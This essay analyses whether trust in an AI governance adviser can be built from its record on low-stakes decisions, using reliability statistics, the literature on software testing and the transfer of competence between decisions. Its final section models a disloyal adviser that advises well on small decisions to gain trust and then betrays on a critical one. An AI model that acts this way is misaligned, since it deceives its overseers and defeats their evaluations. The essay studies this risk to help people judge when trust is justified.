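# Whether the stakes of AI governance decisions rise gradually or jump

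## Trying an adviser on smaller decisions first

AI governance consists of the decisions companies and governments make about how AI is built and used, such as what a model may do for its users, when to release it, and whether to train a stronger one. The people who make these decisions have begun to ask AI systems for advice. One proposal for learning how far to trust an AI adviser is to try it first on decisions where a mistake would do little harm, then move to higher-stakes decisions as its record grows. This works only if there are medium-stakes decisions to try it on, and if those resemble the highest-stakes ones.

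Suppose a company is training a model much stronger than its last. Some staff fear that nobody will be able to control the new model, while others point out that a rival is a few months behind. The board asks the company's best existing model whether to stop the run, and it recommends stopping, with twenty pages of reasons. Nobody on the board can check these reasons, because they depend on how a system that does not yet exist would behave and how the rival would respond. Waiting for the outcome would help the board very little. If the company stops, it never finds out whether the stronger model would have been dangerous. If it carries on and nothing bad happens, the board cannot tell whether it judged well or was lucky. If it carries on and loses control of the model, the board learns too late that the advice was right.

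The advice could still help. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on AI advisers, argues that systems which reason honestly and well might recognise an intelligence explosion (a runaway in which AI systems build ever better AI systems) as dangerous, and that people could coordinate around their warning. It also lists ways the advice could go wrong. Developers have a motive to train away a model's concerns about AI development, and in the case above, the company seeking the advice also trained the adviser. A model that tends to flatter may also tell a board what its members hope to hear.

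A board that follows the recommendation is deferring, which means acting on an AI's judgement without being able to check it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the word for a larger handover, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The essay starts from the premise that competition will make it steadily harder not to defer.

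### What hospitals do with junior doctors

Hospitals face a milder version of the board's problem whenever a new doctor arrives. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, take on more responsibility under less supervision until they practise alone. *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* notes that too little supervision endangers patients and too much holds back the resident's learning. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives an example of a single step. A supervisor decides whether to be in the room while a senior student takes the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough, then makes the same decision for a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain. The main difference between the two cases is how much could go wrong. The student does the same task with the same skills, and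 the supervisor can check the result by asking the patient again.

Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, apply the scheme to AI tools in medical schools. They order the levels by how serious an uncaught error would be. Clerical help, such as summarising and translating, is lowest. Study aids, simulated patients and the drafting of exam questions come next, and the highest permitted level is advice to the committees that judge students' competence. Unreviewed AI decisions about admissions, grading or progression are assigned level 0, outside this progression, so a good record at lower levels is not enough to permit them.

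They also say that the comparison with trainees is imperfect. A trainee learns from a supervisor's correction and is morally responsible for the outcome. Neither is true of an AI system, which may also get worse without warning when its developer updates it. This last difference matters a good deal for a governance adviser, because a company that replaces its model every few months is in effect trusting each new model with larger decisions on the basis of an earlier model's record.

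### An example ladder for AI governance

The stakes of a decision are how much people gain or lose depending on whether someone makes it well, including losses that nobody can undo. A ladder of stakes is a series of decisions ordered from lowest stakes to highest, on which people try an adviser in that order. A rung is a group of decisions with similar stakes. The adviser's track record is its past recommendations and what people know about how good they were. Critical decisions, at the top of the ladder, are those whose failure could be catastrophic and would leave no chance to try again.

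In AI governance, the decision with the lowest stakes might be how to word a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with a model. The next decisions, in rising order, are when to release a model, whether to restrict who may use it, and whether to withdraw a model that customers already depend on. A company or state faces higher stakes when it agrees a pause with a rival, and the highest when it hands AI research to AI systems, which from then on build their own successors. The board's question about stopping a training run belongs next to the pause. This order rests on a rough guess at the size of the possible loss, and the middle is debatable because releasing a model that anyone can copy may do more lasting harm than withdrawing a popular one.

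Companies already make lower-stakes decisions, and some of these bring quick feedback. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which belongs to a class of models it had at first judged too dangerous to release because they were skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. The release included a covert limit on using the model for AI research. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic dropped the limit a day later. Anthropic could reverse the limit almost at once, but withdrawing the model would not take back whatever an attacker had already found with it.

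### Four ways for neighbouring rungs to differ

That contrast suggests that "bigger" and "smaller" are too crude for comparing decisions. Decisions on neighbouring rungs can be alike or different in four respects. The first is the size of the possible loss, which is how much worse things turn out after a bad decision than after a good one. The second is reversibility, which is how much of the damage someone can still undo after noticing the mistake, and what they must give up to do so. The third is the kind of problem, which determines the knowledge and skill a good answer requires. The fourth is how long people must wait for evidence of the results, and how well that evidence separates good advice from luck.

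Published work on delegation makes similar distinctions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of tasks that might be delegated to an AI agent. Criticality (how severe a failure would be), reversibility and verifiability (how hard and costly it is to check the result) are separate entries. Three others, complexity, subjectivity and dependence on context, together cover much of what "kind of problem" means. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, varied severity and reversibility separately across five everyday tasks. In one task the agent sent an email to a professor, which was a small matter but could not be undone. In another it compared three internship offers, a choice that may matter more, but the student can still ignore the recommendation.

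The table applies the four respects to the example ladder. The entries are judgements, and some would change with the details of a case.

| Decision | Possible loss | Can anyone undo it? | Kind of problem | When and how clearly the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording a usage policy | Some misuse gets through, or honest users lose a service | Yes, by rewriting it | Drafting, foreseeing awkward cases | Within days or weeks, through complaints and reports of misuse |
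| Timing a release | Harm from weak safeguards, or lost revenue | A delay, easily; a release, only in part | Weighing test results against competition | Harm may show in months; the value of waiting stays a guess |
| Restricting access to a model | Attackers gain a tool, or defenders lose one | Mostly | Judging who would misuse it | Poorly, since misuse that never happened leaves no trace |
| Withdrawing a deployed model | Customers' services fail, or a continuing harm spreads | Mostly, though some customers will not return | Crisis judgement on thin information | The cost shows at once, the averted harm perhaps never |
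| Agreeing a pause with a rival | A cheating rival takes the lead, or a reckless race goes on | Either side can leave, but may not recover a lost lead | Bargaining with an opponent and verifying its conduct | Over years, and cheating may stay hidden |
| Handing AI research to AI systems | Permanent loss of human control | Possibly not at all | Judging the motives and competence of systems that build their successors | Perhaps only once it is too late to respond |

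Stakes can rise gradually in one of these respects and jump in another. Suppose a company consults an adviser on seven decisions, and the possible loss rises tenfold with each one, from a million dollars to a trillion. The company can reverse any of the first six within a month but can never reverse the seventh. By the seventh, the adviser has a long record, but none of it involves an irreversible decision.

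In the example ladder, the possible loss rises fairly steadily, but the kind of problem changes abruptly between withdrawing a model and agreeing to a pause. Until then the adviser mostly judges the company's own product and customers, but a pause requires bargaining with an opponent who may be lying. Clear feedback ends earlier, around the decision to restrict access, so an examiner could run into trouble halfway up a ladder that looks complete when decisions are ranked only by possible loss.

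These breaks cause different problems. If results never become clear, nobody can score the adviser's record. If the kind of problem changes, people can score the record, but it may reflect the wrong skill. If decisions become irreversible, the evidence about the adviser's skill is as good as before, but people can no longer recover from misjudging it. A jump in the size of the stakes might change the adviser's behavior, if it has reasons to act differently when more is at stake.

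So at each step the proposal needs a comparable predecessor, which is an earlier, smaller decision similar enough to the later one that performance on the first is evidence about performance on the second. Transfer is the degree to which performance carries over from one set of decisions to another. A comparable predecessor need not match the later decision in all four respects. The man with chest pain differed from the woman with the cough in the size of the possible loss, but the student's earlier work was still informative.

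### The gradual view and the jump view

On the gradual view, there are decisions of intermediate stakes, and they are similar enough to their neighbours that trust earned on smaller decisions can carry over to larger ones. Much of the case comes from an essay by Redwood Research, which expects that companies will defer to AI on some tasks while keeping checks on others, and that this partial deference will matter well before anyone defers on everything. A trial could start with projects that are not imminently dangerous and gradually become real deference, with people watching throughout. If AI systems turn out to be fit for everything except strategy, humans can keep making the strategic choices until later systems are ready, though this would be somewhat slower. If the gradual view is right, a board deciding whether to halt will already have followed the adviser's recommendations on week-long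 delays, partial stops and limited agreements with competitors, and will have seen how those went. Bad advisers will also mostly reveal themselves through mistakes that people can recover from.

People who hold the jump view can grant that small decisions are plentiful, but they deny that these are comparable to the critical ones that follow. Redwood Research, in the same essay that describes deference by degrees, concedes that the tests must cover work nobody could have checked, in "a regime we can't afford to run even once". Some of what the systems would do after taking over the work, such as building smarter systems or lobbying governments, is dangerous in itself, so a trial cannot safely include it. The problem is most acute at a trust handoff, the point at which AI systems could do irreparable harm if they chose to. A commenter on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence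 Explosion* adds that AI systems improve fastest where data and feedback are abundant, as in games and coding, and lag in philosophy and long-range strategy. An adviser could then do very well on smaller decisions because those are the ones with feedback. People who hold the jump view expect a long run of reversible, quickly scored decisions, followed by a critical, irreversible one unlike any before it.

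The disagreement is therefore partly factual. For any high-stakes decision, we can check whether a smaller decision of the same kind came first, and whether its result was known in time to inform the larger one.

### Officials who already ask

Political leaders are already consulting AI. Yi (2026) reports in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* that in October 2026 the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, published answers from Google's Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini". Critics had objected that the heads of two agencies, one for serious crimes and one for prosecutions, should not attend Cabinet meetings because their agencies might have to investigate the government. Gemini told Lee that this objection contradicted the law placing the agencies under the president. Opposition politicians asked Gemini their own questions and got warnings about the agencies' independence.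 One of them, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern.

Judged by the four respects, the stakes here are low. The possible loss is modest, and Lee can stop inviting the two officials whenever he likes. But low stakes do not guarantee a usable test. No later event is likely to settle which of Gemini's answers was the better advice, so the episode adds almost nothing to a track record. It is also unclear whose record it would be, because the answers in the dispute varied with who asked and how the question was worded. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) cites two researchers, Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who note that chatbots can answer even identical questions differently.

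The United Arab Emirates has gone further by making an AI system an adviser to its Cabinet. The National Artificial Intelligence System was to join as an advisory member in January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* says the system is also an advisory member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards, so it advises at several levels at once. The Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, says in UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human". But ministers who approve whatever the system recommends have made a decision handoff, meaning that they still sign the decisions but the system in fact makes them.

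Most such advice leaves no public trace, so outsiders can't build a track record from it. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he uses chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking, but his ministry's reply to a freedom of information request appears to contradict him. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* discusses the reply. When reporters aboard Air Force One asked Donald Trump in September 2026 how he uses AI, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that," according to Han.

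## How far a record on smaller decisions supports trust on a larger one

Suppose an adviser has a far better record than any of these governments could show. It has advised a company on sixty small decisions. All its recommendations are public, and later events showed that every one was right. The adviser is honest, so the only worry is that it may be mistaken. The company now wants its advice on a much larger decision.

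### What sixty successes show

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure anyone could be that the sun would rise the next day. His method can also estimate the chance that an adviser who has always been right will be right again. Suppose an observer knows nothing about the adviser's success rate and treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. An adviser with success rate p gets n independent decisions in a row right with probability p^n. Averaged over all possible rates, this comes to 1/(n+1) for n successes and 1/(n+2) for n+1 successes. Dividing 1/(n+2) by 1/(n+1) gives the chance that another success follows the first n, which is (n+1)/(n+2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. The chance is 2/3 after one success, 11/12 after ten, and 61/62, or about 0.98, after sixty.

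That is a best estimate, and a cautious company would also ask how bad the adviser could be and still have produced this record. An adviser with failure rate f gets n decisions in a row right with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they call the shortcut the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the safety of medical treatments, recommends the rule for samples of more than thirty patients and warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless. After sixty successes the bound is 5%, about three times the 1.6% chance of failure that Laplace's rule gives.

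Neither rule takes account of how hard the decisions were. If a poor adviser would also have got all sixty right, the record hardly helps to tell a good adviser from a poor one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much this matters in safety tests of AI models. Suppose unsafe models fail a test 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. A single pass then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. If the test is instead a standard list of prompts, on which an unsafe model does something harmful once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one once in 2,000, it takes about 4,400 harmless answers to shift the odds as far. A company with little time to test an adviser would do well to look for the few past decisions that most advisers got wrong.

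### Ten times the loss needs ten times the trials

The following calculation assumes, for now, that a success on any decision counts fully towards every other. On the ladder of seven decisions described earlier, the possible loss grows tenfold at each step, from $1 million to $1 trillion. After 60 clean trials the failure rate could be as high as 5%, so the company risks an expected loss of up to $50,000 on the lowest rung. To stay within that limit on the next rung, where a failure costs $10 million, it needs a failure rate below 0.5%, and so 600 clean trials. At $1 trillion it needs 60 million clean trials.

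Fewer decisions are available as the number required grows. A large AI company might settle hundreds of questions about its usage policy in a year, but it may negotiate only one pause with a rival, or none. It could make up the shortage with small decisions only if each counted as much as a large one. Even then, no company will ever make 60 million policy decisions whose results it can score.

How far the acceptable risk of failure must fall as decisions get larger depends on whether a failure can be reversed, as well as on the size of the decision. Larger decisions usually bring larger gains, so a company that accepts a 5% risk on a million-dollar contract may reasonably accept the same risk on a ten-million-dollar one, as long as it can survive its failures and collect the gains from its successes. This reasoning doesn't apply to a critical decision, where a single failure would end the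 series and leave no later successes to offset the loss.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to fly aircraft. Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over thirty years. It is hard to show that a program meets this requirement. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the rule of three to calculate that a tester needs about three billion runs without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure in a billion runs.

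Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, how long it would take to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The average wait would be more than 1.1 million years for a tester running one copy and 114 years for a tester running 10,000. They then considered whether it helps to repair the program after each failure and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, six repairs had reduced a program's failure rate to less than one in a thousand inputs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

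Faults that often cause errors are found early, which leaves the ones that rarely do. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Similarly, if a developer corrected an AI adviser after each bad recommendation, its record would improve quickly at first, but the remaining faults would be ones that only unusual decisions reveal.

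Their own calculation uses a version of Laplace's reasoning for continuous time. If a system has run for a time T without failing, and the observer has no other information about it, the chance that it runs for a further time s is T/(T + s). It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. After a year without failure, the chance of ten more is one in eleven. An observer who has tested a system for a thousand hours and expects it to last a million must have believed this almost as firmly before the test.

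A company that consults an adviser on strategy is in a somewhat better position, because it makes few critical decisions. It might accept one failure in a thousand, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli found a similar exception. If a system acts only once a month and testers can run it in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough to show that it meets the one-in-a-billion standard. But they add that someone also has to check whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their own argument about twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They found that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so more of the doubt was about whether the tests scored answers correctly. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what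 testing can show. Scoring strategic advice is far harder than producing it. An AI system can write recommendations for 3,000 hypothetical training runs in an afternoon, but nobody can say which of those runs should have been stopped.

Having the company act only when several advisers agree helps most if their errors are independent. Three advisers who are each wrong one time in a hundred would then all be wrong one time in a million. Engineers tried this approach by having separate teams write the same program. Littlewood and Strigini report that it helped much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that if nothing is known about how the failures depend on each other, a system that fails only when all its parts fail gains nothing from tests of the separate parts. Models trained on much the same text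 are likely to find the same decisions hard, so their agreement about a halt is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

### Starting with more than the record

Some of the same researchers later found a partial solution to the problem. An engineer usually knows more about a program than its test record, such as how simple it is and how thoroughly others have checked it. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, express this knowledge as a probability P that the program has no dangerous faults. A program without such faults never fails. If it has them and fails with probability f at each use, it survives n uses with probability (1 − f)^n. The overall chance of surviving n uses is P + (1 − P)(1 − f)^n, which never falls below P, however large n is. A record without failures then raises confidence above P. Suppose P is 0.5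 and a fleet of cars has used the program for a year without failure. Whatever f is, the chance of a second year without failure is above 80%. If P is 0.9, it is above 95%.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests an explanation for how regulators can sensibly approve a new airliner. It may have made about a thousand test flights before approval, while all the aircraft of its type may eventually make a hundred million or more. At approval, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide the evidence for the next six.

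This is probably the best technical argument for starting small. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, apply it to self-driving vehicles and show how fast the steps can grow. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that there will be no accident in the next period. If that period involves as much driving as all the clean driving so far, the operator must have started with P of at least 0.82. For five times as much driving P must be at least 0.92, and for a hundred times as much it must be at least 0.95, which already equals the operator's target. The record therefore adds meaningful confidence when the next step is small, but confidence in a leap rests almost entirely on what people believed beforehand. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes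 the method as a way to contain risk early while safe operation tightens the predictions.

When an airline adds aircraft, the stakes of each flight do not rise. It makes more flights of the same sort, and a crash on the last is no worse than a crash on the first. Bishop and colleagues' mathematics depends on this sameness, and they warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter. The starting value P is also harder to justify for an adviser than for a program. Engineers can argue that a simple emergency brake for a mining truck has no faults. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have much confidence that a car driving in ordinary traffic is free of faults, and a strategic adviser must handle a wider range of situations than a car does.

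### When competence may not carry over

The methods discussed so far assume that the tests and the next case come from one pool, and newer methods do too. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives testers a bound on the chance of a failure unlike any they have seen. They can update the bound as test results come in and use it to decide when to stop testing. In the simplest case, though, the method assumes that all inputs are independent draws from one distribution. When decisions carry increasingly high stakes, the calculation also has to include the chance that the next decision differs from the earlier ones.

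Let t be the chance that the larger decision draws on the same competence as the smaller ones. If it does, Laplace's rule applies. If it does not, the adviser succeeds at some other rate b, about which the record is silent. The estimated chance that the adviser is right is then:

t(n+1)/(n+2) + (1 − t)b

With the same sixty successes, this example sets b at 0.5, as if the adviser were tossing a coin between halting and carrying on, and t at 0.9 for each step up the ladder. One step up, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.984 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.94. Six steps up, with no trials in between, competence must have carried over six times in a row. The chance of this is 0.9^6, or about 0.53, so the estimate falls to about 0.76. All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured t for strategic advice. The example is meant to show which numbers matter.

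The number of trials on the bottom rung hardly affects the estimate for the top decision, six rungs up. If the company raises that number from sixty to 6,000, the estimate rises from 0.76 to 0.77, and no number of further successes will bring it to 0.78. One success on the rung just below the top raises the estimate much more. Before that test, the chance that competence has carried over five steps is 0.9^5, or 0.59. The adviser succeeds about 98% of the time if competence has carried over and 50% of the time otherwise, so a success is about twice as likely when it has carried over. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the 0.59 to 0.74 and the estimate for the top decision to 0.82. The table gives the results for several records, assuming that competence, once lost, stays lost on higher rungs.

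| The adviser's record, all of it successful | Estimated chance of being right six rungs up |
|---|---|
| 60 decisions at the bottom | 0.76 |
| 6,000 decisions at the bottom | 0.77 |
| 60 at the bottom and one on the rung below the top | 0.82 |
| 60 at the bottom and one on each of the five rungs between | 0.89 |
| 60 at the bottom and two on the rung below the top | 0.87 |
| 60 at the bottom and three on the rung below the top | 0.90 |

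The company should therefore spend its effort on the levels of stakes where its record is missing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a similar technique for studying rare events, in use since the 1950s. Statisticians break the event into stages and multiply the chances of passing from each stage to the next. If an accident needs six things to go wrong in turn, each with a chance of one in ten, a tester who waits for it will see it about once in a million trials. A tester who can start from each stage needs only enough trials at each to measure a chance of one in ten. This requires starting from the intermediate stages as often as needed. A company cannot do that with real decisions, because there may be only one or two at the higher levels, and their results may come too late to help.

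The example also assumes that competence is lost evenly over the ladder, as the gradual view suggests. On the jump view, most of the loss comes at one step. Suppose t is 0.98 for each of the first five steps and 0.59 for the last. The chance of carrying competence all the way up is still 0.53, and the estimate at the top after sixty successes at the bottom is still 0.76. But tests on the middle rungs now add little, because even a perfect record on all of them, however long, cannot raise the estimate for the top decision above about 0.79. With even steps of 0.9, it could reach 0.95. A company that had tested its adviser on every rung but the last would see much the same unbroken run of successes in both cases. If the large drop comes lower down, for example between withdrawing a model and agreeing a pause, the company can test just above it, and a single result there is more informative than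 a hundred from below the drop.

The value of b matters just as much. Setting it at 0.5, a coin toss, is a fair guess when there are two options and the adviser is merely ignorant. That is too high if there are ten options, or if habits that worked on small decisions mislead on large ones. Lowering b to 0.1 cuts the estimate six rungs up from 0.76 to 0.57. For an adviser that hides its aims and waits for a large decision to act on them, b could be close to zero.

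Engineers know this effect from safety cases. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses in support of very low accident rates often turn out to be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of failure at one in ten million, but there is a one in ten chance that it is mistaken and the true figure is one in a hundred. The overall chance of failure is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt about the analysis. Making the analysis ten times more precise without reducing that doubt would barely change the total. Similarly, when a company trusts its adviser on a critical decision, most of its risk comes from 1 − t.

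Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) treat the same problem more carefully and reach a similar result. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, they ask how far a self-driving car's winter record supports confidence in the same car in summer. They assume that an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their numerical example, 1,000 clean winter trips count as much as about 120 clean summer trips. If the car already has 200 summer trips on record, those winter trips raise the assessor's confidence in it from 0.84 to 0.90. The gain levels off with more winter trips, because the assumptions about how the seasons compare limit how much winter driving can add.

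Trust is easier to justify in that example than on the ladder, for two reasons. The car stays the same, while AI companies keep replacing their models, and the move is to easier conditions. An adviser who moves up the ladder usually faces less familiar problems, so nobody could start by being 90% sure that the new decisions are no harder than the old. Littlewood and Strigini add a reason to expect surprises. An engineer can load a bridge with twice the weight it will ever carry and then trust it with ordinary traffic, because more weight means more strain. Software has no such scale, because it fails on particular combinations of events that need not be extreme. If AI advisers are like software in this respect, a large decision is not simply a harder test of the skill that the small ones tested, and the size of the stakes is a poor guide to where that skill will fail.

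### Decisions that belong to no series

Some economists and philosophers would object to this calculation because, in their view, the most important decisions have no set of similar past cases. Frank Knight, an American economist, argued in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) that business judgements mostly concern situations too unusual for statistics. An insurer can count house fires, but a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no table of similar cases, and so no n for the formula. George Shackle, a British economist, went further in *Uncertainty in Economics* (1955). He called a choice crucial if the person making it cannot rule out that it will permanently destroy the conditions for making it again. Publishing a powerful AI model for anyone to copy is such a choice, because the company cannot undo the release and try a delay instead.

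In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised a difficulty in judging the results of choices such as emigrating or starting a family, which can't be undone and which change what the person believes and wants. Someone who was reluctant to have children may be delighted with them ten years later, but by then they are judging the choice by a parent's values. If a state hands much of its government to AI systems, its citizens may also come to want different things. Their approval twenty years later would then be weak evidence that the advice was good by the standards of those who took it.

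The usual reply is that even a unique decision has ordinary parts. To advise a board on halting a training run, an adviser has to interpret safety test results, predict how soon a rival will catch up, estimate what a delay would cost, and guess whether key staff will leave. Questions like these come up often, and most can be answered within months, so the board could score the adviser on each. Knight himself allowed that people in business can assess one another's judgement, even when nobody can calculate the odds of a particular venture.

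This is a strong reply to Knight, because it gives the board something to count, but it supports trust in the whole recommendation less than it seems to. If a good recommendation requires five separate judgements to be right, and the adviser gets each right 98% of the time, it gets all five right about 90% of the time if the errors are independent. The adviser also has to combine the judgements properly. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can often work out the reliability of a mechanical or electronic system from that of its parts, but that this is less dependable for software, where the mistake may lie in how the designer thought the parts would fit. Similarly, an adviser could be right about the rival, the costs and the staff and still give too little weight to a small chance of losing control of the model. Its records on the separate judgements would not reveal this mistake.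 They also don't address Shackle's point that the board gets no second attempt, or Ullmann-Margalit's worry about shifting standards.

Breaking the decision into parts, or comparing it with past ones, also raises what philosophers call the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which class is used. Suppose an adviser has been right in 54 of 60 decisions for this company, in 11 of the 12 where it recommended delay, and in 2 of the 5 that turned on how a rival would respond. A recommendation to halt because a rival will probably halt too belongs to all three classes, so its chance of being right is 90%, 92% or 40%, depending on the class. Always choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve the problem, because the narrowest possible class contains only the current decision and so has no past results.

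In the transfer formula, choosing a broader class of decisions adds trials but lowers t. Three successes on decisions one step away, with t at 0.9, give an estimate of 0.77, about the same as sixty successes from six steps away. But someone has to supply t, and no statistic determines how alike two decisions are. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether software that lands an aircraft is similar to software that carries out the pilot's commands in flight, and answered that no convincing measure of similarity exists. Strigini and Povyakalo call this the underlying difficulty of all prediction from statistics. In a company, it also leaves room for wishful thinking, since executives who want to continue a training run can choose the class in which an adviser who agrees with them looks best.

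### Trusting an adviser with some decisions and not others

An adviser can sometimes be wrong and still help a board, provided its advice leads to better results than the board's own judgement would. If the board would be right about a halt 60% of the time, an adviser that is right 76% of the time is an improvement, as long as its mistakes are no worse than the board's. But an adviser that errs less often could still leave the board worse off than tossing a coin would, if it tends to recommend carrying on when carrying on is fatal.

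Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) make this comparison precise in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. In their basic model, a person can choose for herself or let an AI system choose, and she delegates if she expects to do at least as well that way. The system wants the same things as she does and differs only in what it believes. They first consider universal delegation, which means being willing to hand over any decision problem. A theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues (2021) shows that this is rational exactly when she totally trusts the system. Total trust is demanding because it covers every quantity and every threshold. If she learns that the system expects a quantity to be at least as high as some threshold, she must come to expect this too, whether the quantity is next month's revenue, the number of people an accident would harm, or anything else she might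 bet on. If the system may also want different things, she must also expect to agree with its preferences once she knows what they are.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In the paper's example, a person who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain will be offered a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. Her adviser will say the chance is either 60% or 40%. She believes the adviser is far too timid, because it is certain to rain whenever it says 60% and certain to stay dry whenever it says 40%. If the price is 55 cents, the adviser buys when it will rain and declines when it will not, which is perfect. If the price is 90 cents, the adviser never buys, but she would not have bought on her own 50% estimate either, so she loses nothing by delegating. If it is 10 cents, both of them always buy. She should therefore delegate whatever the price, even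 though she disagrees with the adviser. At 90 cents, for example, she would want to buy the ticket on hearing "60%", but the adviser would refuse it.

Their model assumes that both sides hold consistent probabilities and always choose what they expect to be best, which is not true of boards or present AI systems. Still, it removes one objection to extending trust step by step. A company can delegate release dates to an adviser, watch the results, and keep the decision to halt for itself, without first settling whether the adviser deserves trust on everything.

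But delegation was safe in the rain example because the person knew that the adviser was timid about rain and in which direction it erred. She could not have relied on this to delegate a bet on an election, where the same adviser might be reckless. A company that has learned from sixty product decisions that its adviser is slightly too cautious about release dates faces the same problem when it considers delegating a decision about a halt. It would need to know how the adviser errs about rivals and about models that do not yet exist, and none of the sixty decisions involved either.

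## Advisers that act differently when the stakes rise

The calculations so far assumed an honest adviser that could still be mistaken. An adviser with aims of its own has a reason to give good advice on small decisions, because people will then trust it with larger ones. A double agent who wants to mislead a government about an invasion, for example, may first send it a year of accurate reports on lesser matters.

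In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Joel Sobel (1985) modeled this idea mathematically. A client must decide whether to trust an adviser who may be a friend, who wants what the client wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The client can judge the adviser only by what it does. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, which an enemy can do as well as a friend. An enemy may therefore benefit from advising well on minor matters and then using the trust it has earned to mislead the client on a major one.

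### When waiting pays

A simple version shows how this depends on the steepness of the ladder. Suppose a disloyal adviser can betray a company only once, because the company will notice and never consult it again. The adviser's gain from the betrayal equals the stakes of the decision. The stakes are 1 on the first rung and grow by a factor of r with each rung. The adviser values a gain one rung later at d times the same gain now, where d is between 0 and 1. It may value later gains less because it is impatient or because the company may replace it before the next decision.

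If the adviser betrays the company now, at stakes S, it gains S. If it waits one rung, the gain is worth d × rS, so waiting is better whenever r × d exceeds 1. The same comparison applies on every rung, so an adviser that gains by waiting once will wait until the top. If r × d is below 1, each delay reduces the value of the gain, so the adviser betrays the company on the first decision.

If d is 0.8, meaning a one-in-five chance of replacement before each new decision, the threshold is r = 1.25. A company that wants to raise the stakes from 1 to 1,000 without rewarding delay then needs about 31 steps, because 1.25 to the 31st power is roughly 1,000. An adviser that discounts the future less requires smaller increases at each step.

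| Value of d | Steepest rise per rung that does not reward waiting | Steps needed for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 135 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 688 |

On the earlier ladder of seven decisions, where the possible loss grows tenfold each time, an adviser with d at 0.8 multiplies its expected gain by eight each time it waits. Only an adviser with d below 0.1 would betray the company at the first decision. All others give the same good advice as a loyal adviser until the last decision. If the company began by thinking there was a 10% chance that its adviser was disloyal, it should still think so after sixty good recommendations, or after 6,000. More trials on a rung reduce the doubt about that rung when the adviser is known to be honest, but they don't reduce the doubt about whether an adviser is loyal.

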